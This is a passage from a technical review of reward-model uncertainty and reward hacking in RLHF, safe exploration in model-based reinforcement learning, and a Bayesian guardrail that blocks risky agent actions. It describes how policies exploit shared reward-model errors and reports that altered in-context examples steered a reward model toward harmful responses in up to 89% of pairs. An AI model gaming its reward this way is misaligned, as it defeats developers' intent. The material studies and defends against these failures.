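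*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compares this error with the disagreement among the judges. If the judges have no constant biases of their own, the average squared distance of their scores from the mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which is 0.4σ² for the five judges. This disagreement and the error variance of the mean add up to σ², so as the judges' errors become more correlated, disagreement falls and the error variance rises by the same amount. At ρ = 0.9, disagreement is 0.08σ² and the error variance is 0.92σ².

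Scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose all five judges give a score of 3 to an answer written as a list and 1 to a plain answer. The scores would be the same whether the list is better by 2 or the answers are equally good and every judge overrates lists by 2.

A prior can help only if it contains outside knowledge about the judges. An agent that assumed true quality and shared error were equally variable would halve every lead, attributing the rest to error, and leave the ranking unchanged. The agent would rank the list lower only if it already knew that judges tend to overrate lists.

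Afrin and Shihab also prove a limit on how much the winner's score overstates its quality on average. If the judges have no constant bias and their errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the average overstatement for the best of K responses is at most √(2v log K), where v is the error variance of the judges' mean score. For 64 responses, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 2.9 with one judge, 2.2 with five, and 2.0 with infinitely many.

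In their own tests, a panel of four judges was about as informative as 1.5 independent judges. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. In a separate test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the plain mean of their scores gave a correct answer to 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge and 10.8% for a rule that penalized uncertainty. Neither difference from the plain mean was statistically clear. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%.

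Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for RLHF. Developers usually subtract λ times the KL divergence from the reward, so that the policy π doesn't drift too far from the starting model π₀. The ideal policy then gives each response y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

If the reward model overrates a response by 2, the response's odds increase sevenfold at λ = 1 and about 3,000-fold at λ = 0.25.

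As an ensemble grows, the true reward of its policy approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models that the training process can produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J, where J is the number of ensemble members. If that average is correct, a large enough ensemble removes the reward hacking. If it is biased, adding members moves the policy closer to the one that the biased reward would produce. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, but their theorem is consistent with the lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

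### Making uncertain changes cost more

Instead of lowering the scores of uncertain responses, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, make it more expensive for the policy to move toward them. Ordinary training maximizes the average of r − log(π/π₀) over the policy's responses. Their method multiplies the logarithm by the variance of the response's reward:

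r − σ² × log(π/π₀)

Doubling the probability of a response now incurs a penalty of 0.7 times its variance.

In an artificial problem with three actions, the ordinary method had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than the starting one, which chose at random. Including the variances reduced the chance to 0.15%. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of the problem, their method is never more likely than the ordinary one to produce a policy worse than the starting one. The proof assumes that errors average zero and are independent across responses, and a reward model that overrates every list violates both assumptions.

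The formula for the best policy depends on the ratio of reward to variance, so it can't be right in general. Adding 10 to every reward would change the policy it gives, but not which policy is best.

The experiments compared 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies for each combination of language model and judge. GPT-2 was trained on scores from an ensemble of ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B were trained with larger language models as judges, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which gave each text a range of scores. The variance-aware policies' rewards consistently varied less than those of the ordinary policies.

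This is weaker evidence against reward hacking than it may seem. In the experiments with score ranges, the researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint of the judge's range, so the judge had no systematic error for the policy to exploit. The two training formulas also differ in how closely they hold the policy to the starting model. Wherever the variance is above 1, the variance-aware policy has to stay closer, and this alone could make its results less variable.

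### A prior against superficial features

A Bayesian reward model can also use its prior to discourage reliance on misleading features. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, calculate the reward as

r = Σ θᵢ × Φᵢ

where θᵢ is how strongly a response shows feature i, and Φᵢ is the weight of that feature for all responses. Neither can be negative, and the priors favor values near zero, so that only a few features count. A network learns an approximate posterior over both by variational inference. The aim is for superficial features, such as length, to end up with almost no weight.

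The table shows how accurately reward models based on Gemma 2B predict which of two responses is better. InfoRM is a competing method meant to filter out information irrelevant to the preference.

| Reward model | Held-out data, 40,000 training comparisons | Held-out data, 400,000 | RewardBench, 40,000 | RewardBench, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 72.1% | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
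| InfoRM | 71.6% | 76.2% | 71.2% | 72.7% |
| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 73.2% |

The Bayesian model did better with 40,000 comparisons than the standard one did with 400,000. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123 on a test whose worse responses were deliberately made longer and better formatted.

The evidence from trained policies is less clear. Duan and colleagues used their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model in 50% of comparisons and the original in 22%. Two human experts, who compared 50 pairs of responses, preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31%. These comparisons don't show whether a standard reward model would have done as well. Benchmark results were mixed. Llama 3.1 8B gained 39 points on a trivia test, while another language model lost 12 points on a common-sense test.

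The method has no explicit penalty for uncertain responses, so its gains must come from how the reward model represents those responses. Its posterior is also far from the true Bayesian one, because Duan and colleagues weight the prior terms in their training objective by 10⁻⁵ instead of 1. Like a cold posterior, this small weight tends to make the model overconfident.

### Learning preferences from examples in the prompt

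*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents an in-context reward model that can adopt new preferences without retraining. Its prompt contains N example pairs of responses with the preferred one marked, followed by a new response to score. The model uses the scores of two responses to form a Beta distribution over the probability that people would prefer the first. Training rewards correct predictions and also pulls this distribution toward a uniform prior, with strength λ/N.

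A standard reward model can always fit a training pair slightly better by widening the gap between the two scores. Here, the best probability to assign to the preferred response is

(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

For λ = 0.1, this is 92% with one example and 99% with eight. The distribution's width is less informative, because at the same optimum the Beta distribution's two parameters always add up to 2 + N/λ. This total depends on the number of examples, N, and a training setting, λ, but not on whether the responses resemble anything the model has seen.

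A model based on Qwen3-4B scored 60.5% on the RM-Bench benchmark with one example and 70.8% with 64. A standard reward model scored 70.2% without any examples, so the main advantage is flexibility.

The researchers also reversed the labels on some examples and checked whether the model's choices shifted by the same proportion. With 32 examples, the average gap was 0.26 for an ordinary in-context reward model, 0.25 for one with a Beta distribution but no pull toward the prior, and 0.10 for the full method, so the pull toward the prior accounts for almost all the improvement.

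This flexibility is also a safety risk, because anyone who can change the examples can change what the model rewards. When every example favored the more harmful or dishonest response, the model followed that preference in up to 89% of new pairs.

### Doing without a posterior

A KL penalty limits how far a model drifts from its starting point during training, and it requires no estimate of uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with different penalty strengths λ, using a single reward model of the smallest size. The larger evaluator scored the assistant −0.35 at λ = 0.025, 1.43 at λ = 0.1 and 0.64 at λ = 0.3. A well-chosen penalty thus prevented most of the damage, but one that was too strong also prevented useful changes. The best ensemble of five small reward models reached 1.75. With the largest reward models, the best scores were 2.32 for a single model and 2.69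 for an ensemble, which did best with a much weaker KL penalty.

A larger reward model can replace an ensemble of smaller ones. In the same experiment, a single model with 3 billion parameters scored 2.32, almost as high as the best ensemble of five models with 770 million parameters each (2.38), and far higher than the best ensemble of the smallest models.

The KL divergence is an imperfect measure of drift. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling comes close to the highest reward possible for a given divergence, while common training algorithms reach much lower rewards. Two policies with the same divergence can therefore have changed in very different ways. At high divergences, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt to stay near the highest possible reward, which is too much computation for most uses.

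Better data can correct an error that every reward model shares. If the language model has started to write lists everywhere, people can compare those lists with plain answers, much as Brown and colleagues added a recording of idle play to correct their video-game rewards. In principle, researchers could use uncertainty to choose which comparisons to collect. But Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. We would expect this if the models in the ensemble share the most serious errors, because they don't disagree about those.

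For some tasks, a program can check the answer. Hong and colleagues trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and compared a reward for exactly correct answers with two learned rewards. The model solved 37.2% of a 500-question test before training. It solved 50.4% after training with the exact checker, 51.4% with a standard reward model and 53.8% with their in-context reward model, whose prompt contained eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The best learned reward beat the checker by 17 questions, about what chance could produce. Still, the learned rewards did no worse than the checker here, perhaps because they can distinguish between two wrong answers, while the checker gives both zero.

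A checker avoids the errors of a learned judge only when its test covers everything people want. It can confirm the answer to an equation, but developers still need human judgement, or a model of it, to assess whether a summary is useful or advice is kind.

### What leading developers have disclosed

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 learned from human feedback, but their developers have published little about handling uncertainty in the reward models. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, a family of models with downloadable weights, gives one of the clearer accounts. It lists weight-averaged reward models among the training signals, along with the results of running code and the correct answers to mathematics problems. Weight averaging merges several fine-tuned reward models into one, which takes less computation to run than an ensemble but gives a single score and no measure of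 disagreement.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in 2025, explaining that neural reward models could suffer from reward hacking during large-scale training. Most experiments with Bayesian reward models have used language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear whether their gains would persist under the much heavier optimization that leading models undergo.

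## Safe exploration with learned models of the environment

A robot that learns by trial and error can do damage on any attempt, whereas a language model that writes a bad answer during training usually harms nobody. SafeOpt addressed this risk for a drone with two adjustable gains, but a policy that steers a robot by camera can have hundreds of thousands of adjustable weights, far too many to search on a grid. Researchers therefore have the robot learn a model of how its environment responds to actions, so it can predict what a new policy would do before trying it.

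### A limit on expected cost

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to the reward. The agent looks for the policy with

the highest E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

where both averages are over the luck within an episode. In Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, hitting obstacles adds to the cost, and the limit d is 25.

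Many algorithms for this problem aim only for a final policy that meets the limit. Safe exploration is harder because every policy the agent runs while learning must meet it too. This is impossible without prior knowledge, since an agent that knows nothing about its environment has no basis for judging its first policy safe.

### Counting transitions

In a small environment, the agent can keep a table of transition counts, as in Bayes-adaptive planning. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, turn these counts into a Dirichlet posterior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. If αⱼ is the count for outcome j, including the prior's imaginary observations, and α₀ is the total, then the probability of outcome j has

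mean: αⱼ / α₀

variance: αⱼ(α₀ − αⱼ) / (α₀²(α₀ + 1))

Suppose a robot on a ledge can move forward, slide sideways or fall. It starts with one imaginary observation of each outcome, then moves forward seven times and slides once. The counts are now 8, 2 and 1, so the estimated risk of falling is 9.1%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points. With ten times as many real observations in the same proportions, the estimated risk would be about 1.2%, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points.

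To look further ahead, the agent works backward from the states it can see are unsafe:

risk over n + 1 steps = Σ P(next state) × (risk over n steps from there)

Unsafe states have a risk of 1, and the calculation assumes the agent takes the safest available action at every later step. If the robot would face a further risk of 5% after moving forward and 20% after sliding, its two-step risk is 8/11 × 5% + 2/11 × 20% + 1/11, or about 16%.

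The agent also needs an estimate of how uncertain this figure is. Mitta and colleagues approximate its variance from the variances and covariances of the transition probabilities, treating the risk as a linear function of them. They then apply Cantelli's inequality, by which any random quantity exceeds its mean by k standard deviations or more with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). For 90% confidence, k is 3, and the robot's immediate risk of falling is less than 34%. The exact posterior gives a bound of 21%, so the inequality is conservative, but it also works for risks over several steps, where the exact posterior is hard to compute.

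The table cannot generalize because it keeps separate counts for each state and action. A robot that falls off one ledge learns nothing about a similar ledge elsewhere. The problem is worse for a robot that sees through a camera, because it almost never gets the same image twice.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

Yarden As and several co-authors developed methods for camera images in a series of papers. The first, As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, introduced LAMBDA. It learns a world model, a neural network that compresses images into an internal state and predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. LAMBDA approximates the posterior over the network's weights with SWAG, then repeats these steps:

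1. Draw several world models from the posterior.
2. Simulate the current policy in each of them.
3. Take the highest predicted reward and the highest predicted cost, even if they come from different models.
4. Adjust the policy to raise this reward while keeping this cost within the limit.

Suppose five models predict rewards of 10, 14, 11, 12 and 9 for a policy, and costs of 18, 22, 20, 31 and 19. If the cost limit is 25, a planner that averaged the models would accept the policy, because the average cost is 22. LAMBDA uses the highest predicted cost, 31, and rejects it. It also uses the highest predicted reward, 14, instead of the average of 11.2, which encourages it to try policies that might turn out well.

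LAMBDA enforces the limit with a penalty on each unit of cost. The penalty rises while the predicted cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Unlike a fixed penalty, it eventually outweighs any reward, but the policy can break the limit while the penalty is still rising.

Of the methods tested on six Safety-Gym tasks, only LAMBDA met the cost limit in all of them by the end of training, though it failed to learn one task, pushing a box to a goal. A version that averaged the sampled models found policies that were less safe and earned less reward. As and colleagues left open how to meet the limit during training as well. In a later comparison in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) found that LAMBDA needed about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to get within the limit.

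Their own method, CERL, replaced the rising penalty with a logarithmic barrier. It maximizes

reward + η × log(d − worst predicted cost)

(The paper prints a minus sign before η, which would pull the policy toward the limit.) With η = 1, moving from 5 below the limit to 1 below it lowers the score by 1.6, and moving from 5 below to 0.1 below lowers it by 3.9. The logarithm falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit, so a policy that starts on the safe side tends to stay there. CERL was the only one of three methods to stay within the limit throughout training, but it also used a neural ensemble in place of SWAG, so the barrier may not be the only reason.

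### Safe from the first episode

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, added a theory of how an agent can widen the range of policies it knows to be safe. The version they analyze works as follows:

1. Start with a set of policies known to be safe, for example from a simulator or demonstrations.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the transitions seen so far. A model of the environment is plausible if all its predictions lie within β standard deviations of the mean, now and after every earlier episode.
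3. For each safe policy, find the worst-case cost, which is the highest expected cost under any plausible model.
4. Add a new policy to the safe set if the worst-case cost of a similar safe policy, plus the most by which the two policies' costs could differ, is within the limit.
5. Run the safe policy that should pass through the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. Record the results and return to step 2.
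6. After a set number of episodes, stop exploring and maximize reward within the safe set.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a safe policy has a true cost of 15 but an estimated worst-case cost of 24. A similar policy whose cost could be up to 5 higher is not yet allowed, because its cost could reach 29. If further runs of safe policies lower the first estimate to 17, the similar policy's worst case falls to 22, so it is allowed. An agent that only pursued reward might never collect this evidence or reach better policies outside its starting set.

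As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the limit. They also prove that after enough exploration the agent finds a policy whose reward is within a chosen margin of the best it could safely reach. The proof assumes that the environment and the cost change smoothly, that the noise is normally distributed and equally strong everywhere, and that at least one starting policy is safe. It also requires a known upper bound on the RKHS norm of the environment's dynamics, the same condition that is a problem for SafeOpt.

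The constants in the theorem are far from practical. The required number of exploration episodes grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, which is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 steps. Step 4 is also extremely strict. With 1,000 steps, a cost of up to 1 per step and 5 units of room below the limit, its formula allows a new policy only if the policy's actions would shift the next state by at most five millionths of the noise's standard deviation.

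### From the proof to a camera

As and colleagues therefore used simpler versions in their experiments.

| | Proof | Gaussian process experiments | Camera experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the environment | Gaussian process | Gaussian process | Ensemble of neural world models |
| Worst-case cost | Highest over all plausible models | Highest among a limited number of simulated trajectories | Predicted cost plus λ times the ensemble's disagreement |
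| Enforcing the limit | Choose only from the safe set | Large penalty for exceeding it | Logarithmic barrier |

The camera version's policy has 750,000 parameters. The researchers choose its λ, and the penalized cost is an upper bound only if λ is large enough. The agent doesn't start from a known safe policy. It first collects 200,000 steps of data, or 200 episodes, in a warm-up that the researchers compare to an initial period under supervision. They don't count safety violations during this warm-up. It is only 4% of the 5 million training steps, but a real robot would have to get through it without serious damage.

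The Gaussian process version of ActSafe controlled a pendulum that must not swing too fast and a cart that must stay near the center of its track while swinging up a pole. It stayed within the limits on both tasks during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with only the mean of the Gaussian process broke the limits, as did OPAX, an algorithm that explores without safety constraints.

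As and colleagues give most results for the camera version as graphs rather than counts. On three Safety-Gym tasks, this version had far lower safety costs during training than LAMBDA or CPO, a standard method that doesn't learn a model. On three harder tasks with rare rewards, it exceeded the limit once in total. A simulated humanoid robot walking between poles also had far fewer violations with ActSafe than with OPAX.

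Some of this safety comes from the optimizer rather than the model's uncertainty. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with LAMBDA's rising penalty but kept the same warm-up data, the agent exceeded the limit during training. In another test, they trained the agent in a simulated environment and then changed the motor gearing and floor friction. The agent didn't always adapt safely if either the barrier or the penalty for disagreement was missing.

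### A constraint on every sampled model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the search for the worst case. Its method, SBSRL, draws M possible models of the environment and requires the policy to meet the cost limit in each. In the version the paper analyzes, the samples come from a Gaussian process prior. After each episode, SBSRL clips the samples' predictions to the current confidence bounds, so the samples become more alike and the constraint becomes less restrictive.

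ActSafe gathers information for a fixed number of episodes before it optimizes for reward, whereas SBSRL optimizes for reward from the start but requires each policy to pass through a minimum total amount of model uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, this requirement changes nothing. When no safe policy can meet it, the agent has little left to learn and stops exploring.

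With Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode on the pendulum and cart tasks, while planning with the mean model exceeded it on both. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first.

Vignola and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks and tested the resulting method, SBSRL, on five simulated tasks, including a racing car, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. They trained five starting models from existing data and ran SBSRL five times from each, for 25 runs per task. They report that SBSRL stayed within the cost limits throughout training. A version that averaged the ensemble's cost predictions earned similar rewards but did not consistently stay within the limits.

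### How many samples are enough?

The safety proof requires at least one of the M samples to be close to the true environment everywhere. It achieves this with confidence 1 − δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp(−D × (B²/2 + φ))

Here D is the number of state coordinates, B is the limit on the RKHS norm, and exp(−φ) is the probability that a random draw stays within a distance ζ of the prior mean everywhere. With B = 2, φ = 2 and 95% confidence, one coordinate requires 163 samples, four require about 27 million, and seven require about 4 trillion.

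A φ of 2 is also optimistic. Since the closest sample still differs slightly from the truth, SBSRL must lower the cost limit by

ζ × √D × T² × C / (standard deviation of the noise)

where T is the number of steps and C is the highest cost per step. With 100 steps, four coordinates and C = 1, keeping this reduction to 1 requires a sample that matches the true environment to within 1/20,000 of the noise's standard deviation. Unless the prior is already extremely precise, φ would then be far above 2.

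Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. They describe the formula as a conservative worst case and say far fewer samples are enough in practice. They claim no guarantee for the neural network version.

If the real environment is one more draw from the same distribution as the samples, a policy chosen in advance would have a higher real cost than in all 30 samples with probability 1/31, or about 3%. With five samples, the probability is 1/6. A higher cost doesn't always violate the limit, because the policy may be well below it. But the optimizer chooses the policy using these same samples, so it can find one that is safe in all five and unsafe elsewhere. In a test on the cart task, five networks were enough to stay within the limit, and larger ensembles stayed further below it but earned slightly less reward.

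How the samples are drawn also matters. In their main Gaussian process experiments, Vignola and colleagues drew a fresh prediction at every step, as ActSafe does, instead of following one sampled model through the whole episode. If errors simply add up over 100 steps, a model that is off by 1 in the same direction at every step ends up off by 100, while independent errors of that size partly cancel and typically add up to about 10. Fresh draws can therefore miss an environment that is consistently worse than expected, and the proof doesn't cover this way of sampling.

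The difference didn't show up on these two tasks. Neither fresh draws nor samples from the prior that the agent kept throughout training caused violations. Whole models newly drawn from each episode's posterior caused a small violation on the cart task. The reported mean and standard deviation imply that it occurred in one of five runs, where the average cost exceeded the limit of 1.5 by about 0.03.

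### What an average leaves out

All of these guarantees apply to the expected cost. Suppose each step in contact with an obstacle has a cost of 1. One robot brushes an obstacle for 25 steps in every episode. Another touches nothing in 39 episodes out of 40 but spends all 1,000 steps of the remaining one pressed against an obstacle. Both have an average cost of 25 per episode, which meets the Safety-Gym limit.

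The theorems guarantee with probability 1 − δ that the expected cost stays within the limit for every policy the agent uses. As Vignola and colleagues state explicitly, this doesn't bound the cost of the worst single episode, so it doesn't exclude the first robot.

Rare disasters are also easy to miss in testing. The first robot would get through 88% of five-episode tests without a disaster, 78% of ten-episode tests, and 28% of 50-episode tests. Vignola and colleagues used five evaluation episodes when they compared ways of sampling, the CERL experiments used ten, and the ActSafe camera experiments used 50.

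A designer can write a stricter constraint within the same framework by giving a disaster a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, and setting the limit at 0.001. The expected cost is then the probability of a disaster, if a disaster ends the episode. But by the rule of 3, confirming this limit for a single policy by testing alone would take about 3,000 episodes without a disaster, and the policy changes as the agent learns. Most of the evidence would have to come from the model, whose training data may include nothing like the disaster.

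### Checking each action

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter called UPSi. UPSi searches for the action closest to the robot's proposed one that can begin a safe plan. At every step of the plan, every state the robot might reach, allowing for noise, must satisfy the safety constraints. The plan must also end in a region where a backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

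UPSi uses an ensemble of neural networks to predict these states, and the plan must stay where the ensemble is reliable. For each coordinate of the state, it computes

certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

and requires the average over all coordinates to exceed a threshold. If the noise variance is 0.04, a disagreement variance of 0.01 gives a certainty of 0.8, and one of 0.36 gives 0.1. This prevents the planner from exploiting regions where the model is mostly guessing.

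However, the average can hide complete uncertainty about an important coordinate. If the certainty is 1 for nine coordinates and 0 for the tenth, the average is 0.9, even if the tenth is the distance to a wall. The proof also assumes that the ensemble's average prediction is correct wherever its certainty is high, which fails if all the networks share an error. Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a simplified version on standard benchmarks and report that exploration was much safer than with earlier neural-network filters, while performance was similar to that of an ordinary model-based agent.

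Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, object that a limit on average cost allows unsafe actions as long as they are rare. Their filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Each action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

If h is the distance to a wall, a robot 2 meters away with α = 0.1 must still be at least 1.8 meters away after the next step. The robot can keep approaching, but only in ever smaller steps, so it never reaches the wall. The filter makes the smallest change to the agent's action that satisfies the condition. If no action satisfies it, the filter allows a violation but penalizes it heavily.

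CAPSULE predicts the next state with an ensemble of networks trained in advance, then subtracts a safety margin from the prediction. In the published formula, this margin is a multiple of the average noise that the networks predict. The margin leaves out disagreement between the networks, so it doesn't automatically grow in unfamiliar situations. Subtracting it is also cautious only if lower values are more dangerous. If a robot is approaching a wall at position 10 from a lower position, subtracting the margin makes the robot seem farther from the wall.

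Filters work with almost any learning algorithm, but they don't guide exploration. As and colleagues point out that a filtered agent can explore arbitrarily badly, because the filter only blocks or alters actions and doesn't search for ones that would help extend the safe region.

### What caution costs

ActSafe earned less reward than less cautious methods in several tests. On the pendulum and cart tasks, it ended with lower rewards than OPAX and the version that used only the mean model. In Safety-Gym, it did slightly worse than LAMBDA. Pessimism also sometimes reduced the reward when the researchers changed the simulated environment.

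But a safety constraint can also help an agent learn. In one version of the cart task, the agent received a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was centered. ActSafe learned the task after exploring for 1 million steps within the safety limit, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues suggest that OPAX spent time in unsafe regions that offered no benefit. This advantage depends on the best behavior being safe.

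Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, where collisions do no harm and researchers can reset the robot at will. The exception is SBSRL's test on a remote-controlled racing car, which had to drive around a stack of tires to reach a target. Vignola and colleagues first collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving at 60 control steps per second, with a safe but mediocre policy. An ensemble of five networks trained on this data and then kept learning over 75 episodes on the real car.

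The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions but allowed light contact with the tires. SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the ensemble's average prediction of the energy loss lost more energy during training. The reported energy loss at each episode is an average over three runs, which can stay within the limit even if the car hits the tires hard in one of them.

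## A guardrail that estimates the probability of harm

The safety filters in the previous section check each action against a condition that engineers can write down, such as a minimum distance to a wall. Nobody can write such a condition for every kind of harm an AI agent could do by sending emails, running code or giving medical advice, and nobody can test the agent on every possible request. Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors propose a guardrail, a separate program that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out when such an estimate is at least as high as the true risk. They treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and leave how to collect data about it to future work.

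### When the average is too low

A theory, in this method, is an account of the environment detailed enough to give a probability for every observation and for harm. Suppose four theories fit the data so far, and an agent proposes an action:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
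| D | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The last column adds up to 0.096, which is the posterior predictive probability of harm. A guardrail with a 10% limit would therefore allow the action. If the posterior is right, harm would follow about 9.6% of the time across many unrelated decisions like this one. But 9.6% is not an upper limit on the risk of this action, because there is a 15% chance that C or D is true, and then the risk is 40% or 90%.

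Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. A vote gives a good answer only if the majority agrees with that expert. The most alarming forecast is never lower than the true risk, but acting on it lets one badly mistaken expert veto everything. As a compromise, their bounds use only the forecasts of theories with enough posterior probability.

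### A bound for independent data

If the observations are independent draws from one source, the true theory eventually has a higher posterior than any other. With each observation, the natural logarithm of its odds against a rival grows on average by the KL divergence between the two. For example, if a coin lands heads 80% of the time and a rival theory puts the rate at 50%, the average gain is 0.19 per toss. Starting from even odds, 50 tosses typically give odds of about 15,000 to 1 in favor of the true theory.

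The guardrail then uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. In the table this "cautious theory" is D, so the estimated risk is 90%. The proof that this estimate is high enough takes three steps:

1. After enough data, the true theory's posterior is at least as large as the cautious theory's.
2. The cautious theory has the largest product, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's.
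3. A product can be as large with a posterior no larger only if the predicted harm is at least as large. The cautious theory's estimate is therefore at least the true risk.

The theorem shows that the bound holds after enough observations but doesn't give the number, and before then the bound can fail. For example, if one theory has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.1, and another has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.8, the products are 0.09 and 0.08. The guardrail therefore uses the first theory and estimates a risk of 10%, even if the second is true and the real risk is 80%.

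### A bound for data the agent collects itself

An agent that learns while acting doesn't collect independent data, because each action depends on what it has already seen. As a result, the true theory may never become more probable than a false one. Suppose two theories start out equally probable. A warning light has a 5% chance of coming on at start-up under the true theory and a 100% chance under the false one, and the two theories make identical predictions after that. If the light comes on, the true theory's posterior drops to 4.8% and stays there.

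Such bad luck is rare, and Bengio and colleagues use a known result to limit how rare:

1. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory, so that W rises when the truth looks less plausible.
2. On average, W doesn't rise. With the two coin theories at even odds, W is 2. Heads has an 80% chance and takes W to 1.625, and tails has a 20% chance and takes it to 3.5. The average is still 2.
3. If a positive quantity doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Otherwise an investor could buy it at the start, sell at that level and make money on average.
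4. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

If four theories start out equally probable and δ = 0.05, there is a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior never drops below 1.25%.

The guardrail can therefore ignore theories below some level. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. The theories it keeps form a credible set. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at every step, and for every action

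true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the credible set

In the example, A is always in the set. B has 29% of the combined posterior of A and B, C has 10.5% of the combined posterior of A, B and C, and D has 5% of the total posterior.

| α | Theories in the set | Estimated risk | Guaranteed confidence, if all four started equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, B | 0.02 | 20% |
| 0.1 | A, B, C | 0.4 | 60% |
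| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 96% |

With α = 0.2, the estimate is lower than the plain average and the guarantee is almost useless. At α = 1, only the most probable theory remains, so the guardrail uses a point estimate again. A designer who raises α to make the agent more useful can lose the guarantee without noticing, because the condition for the guarantee depends on the prior of a theory nobody has identified.

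Bengio and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that doesn't need the credible set. This bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior and the probability of harm under it, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example it is 0.045 / (0.05 × 0.25) = 3.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

### The exploding bandit

To test the guardrails, the researchers built a bandit problem with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features. Its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with a uniform prior over all 1,024 possible lists. It chooses arms with probabilities that rise with their expected reward, so an arm whose expected reward is 2 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

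If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, about 4.1. Pulling an arm with an average reward of 2 therefore causes an explosion less than 2% of the time, compared with about 13% for an average of 3 and about 45% for an average of 4. The agent's goal conflicts with safety by design, as a company's pursuit of profit can.

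Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. A guardrail removed any arm whose estimated risk was above a chosen limit, and the episode ended if the guardrail removed every arm. The paper shows the results as curves, without exact numbers.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm (not available in practice) | Near zero with a strict limit, frequent with a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
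| Posterior average | Zero with a strict limit, frequent with looser ones | Moderate |
| Credible set, α near 0 | Few, even with a loose limit | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
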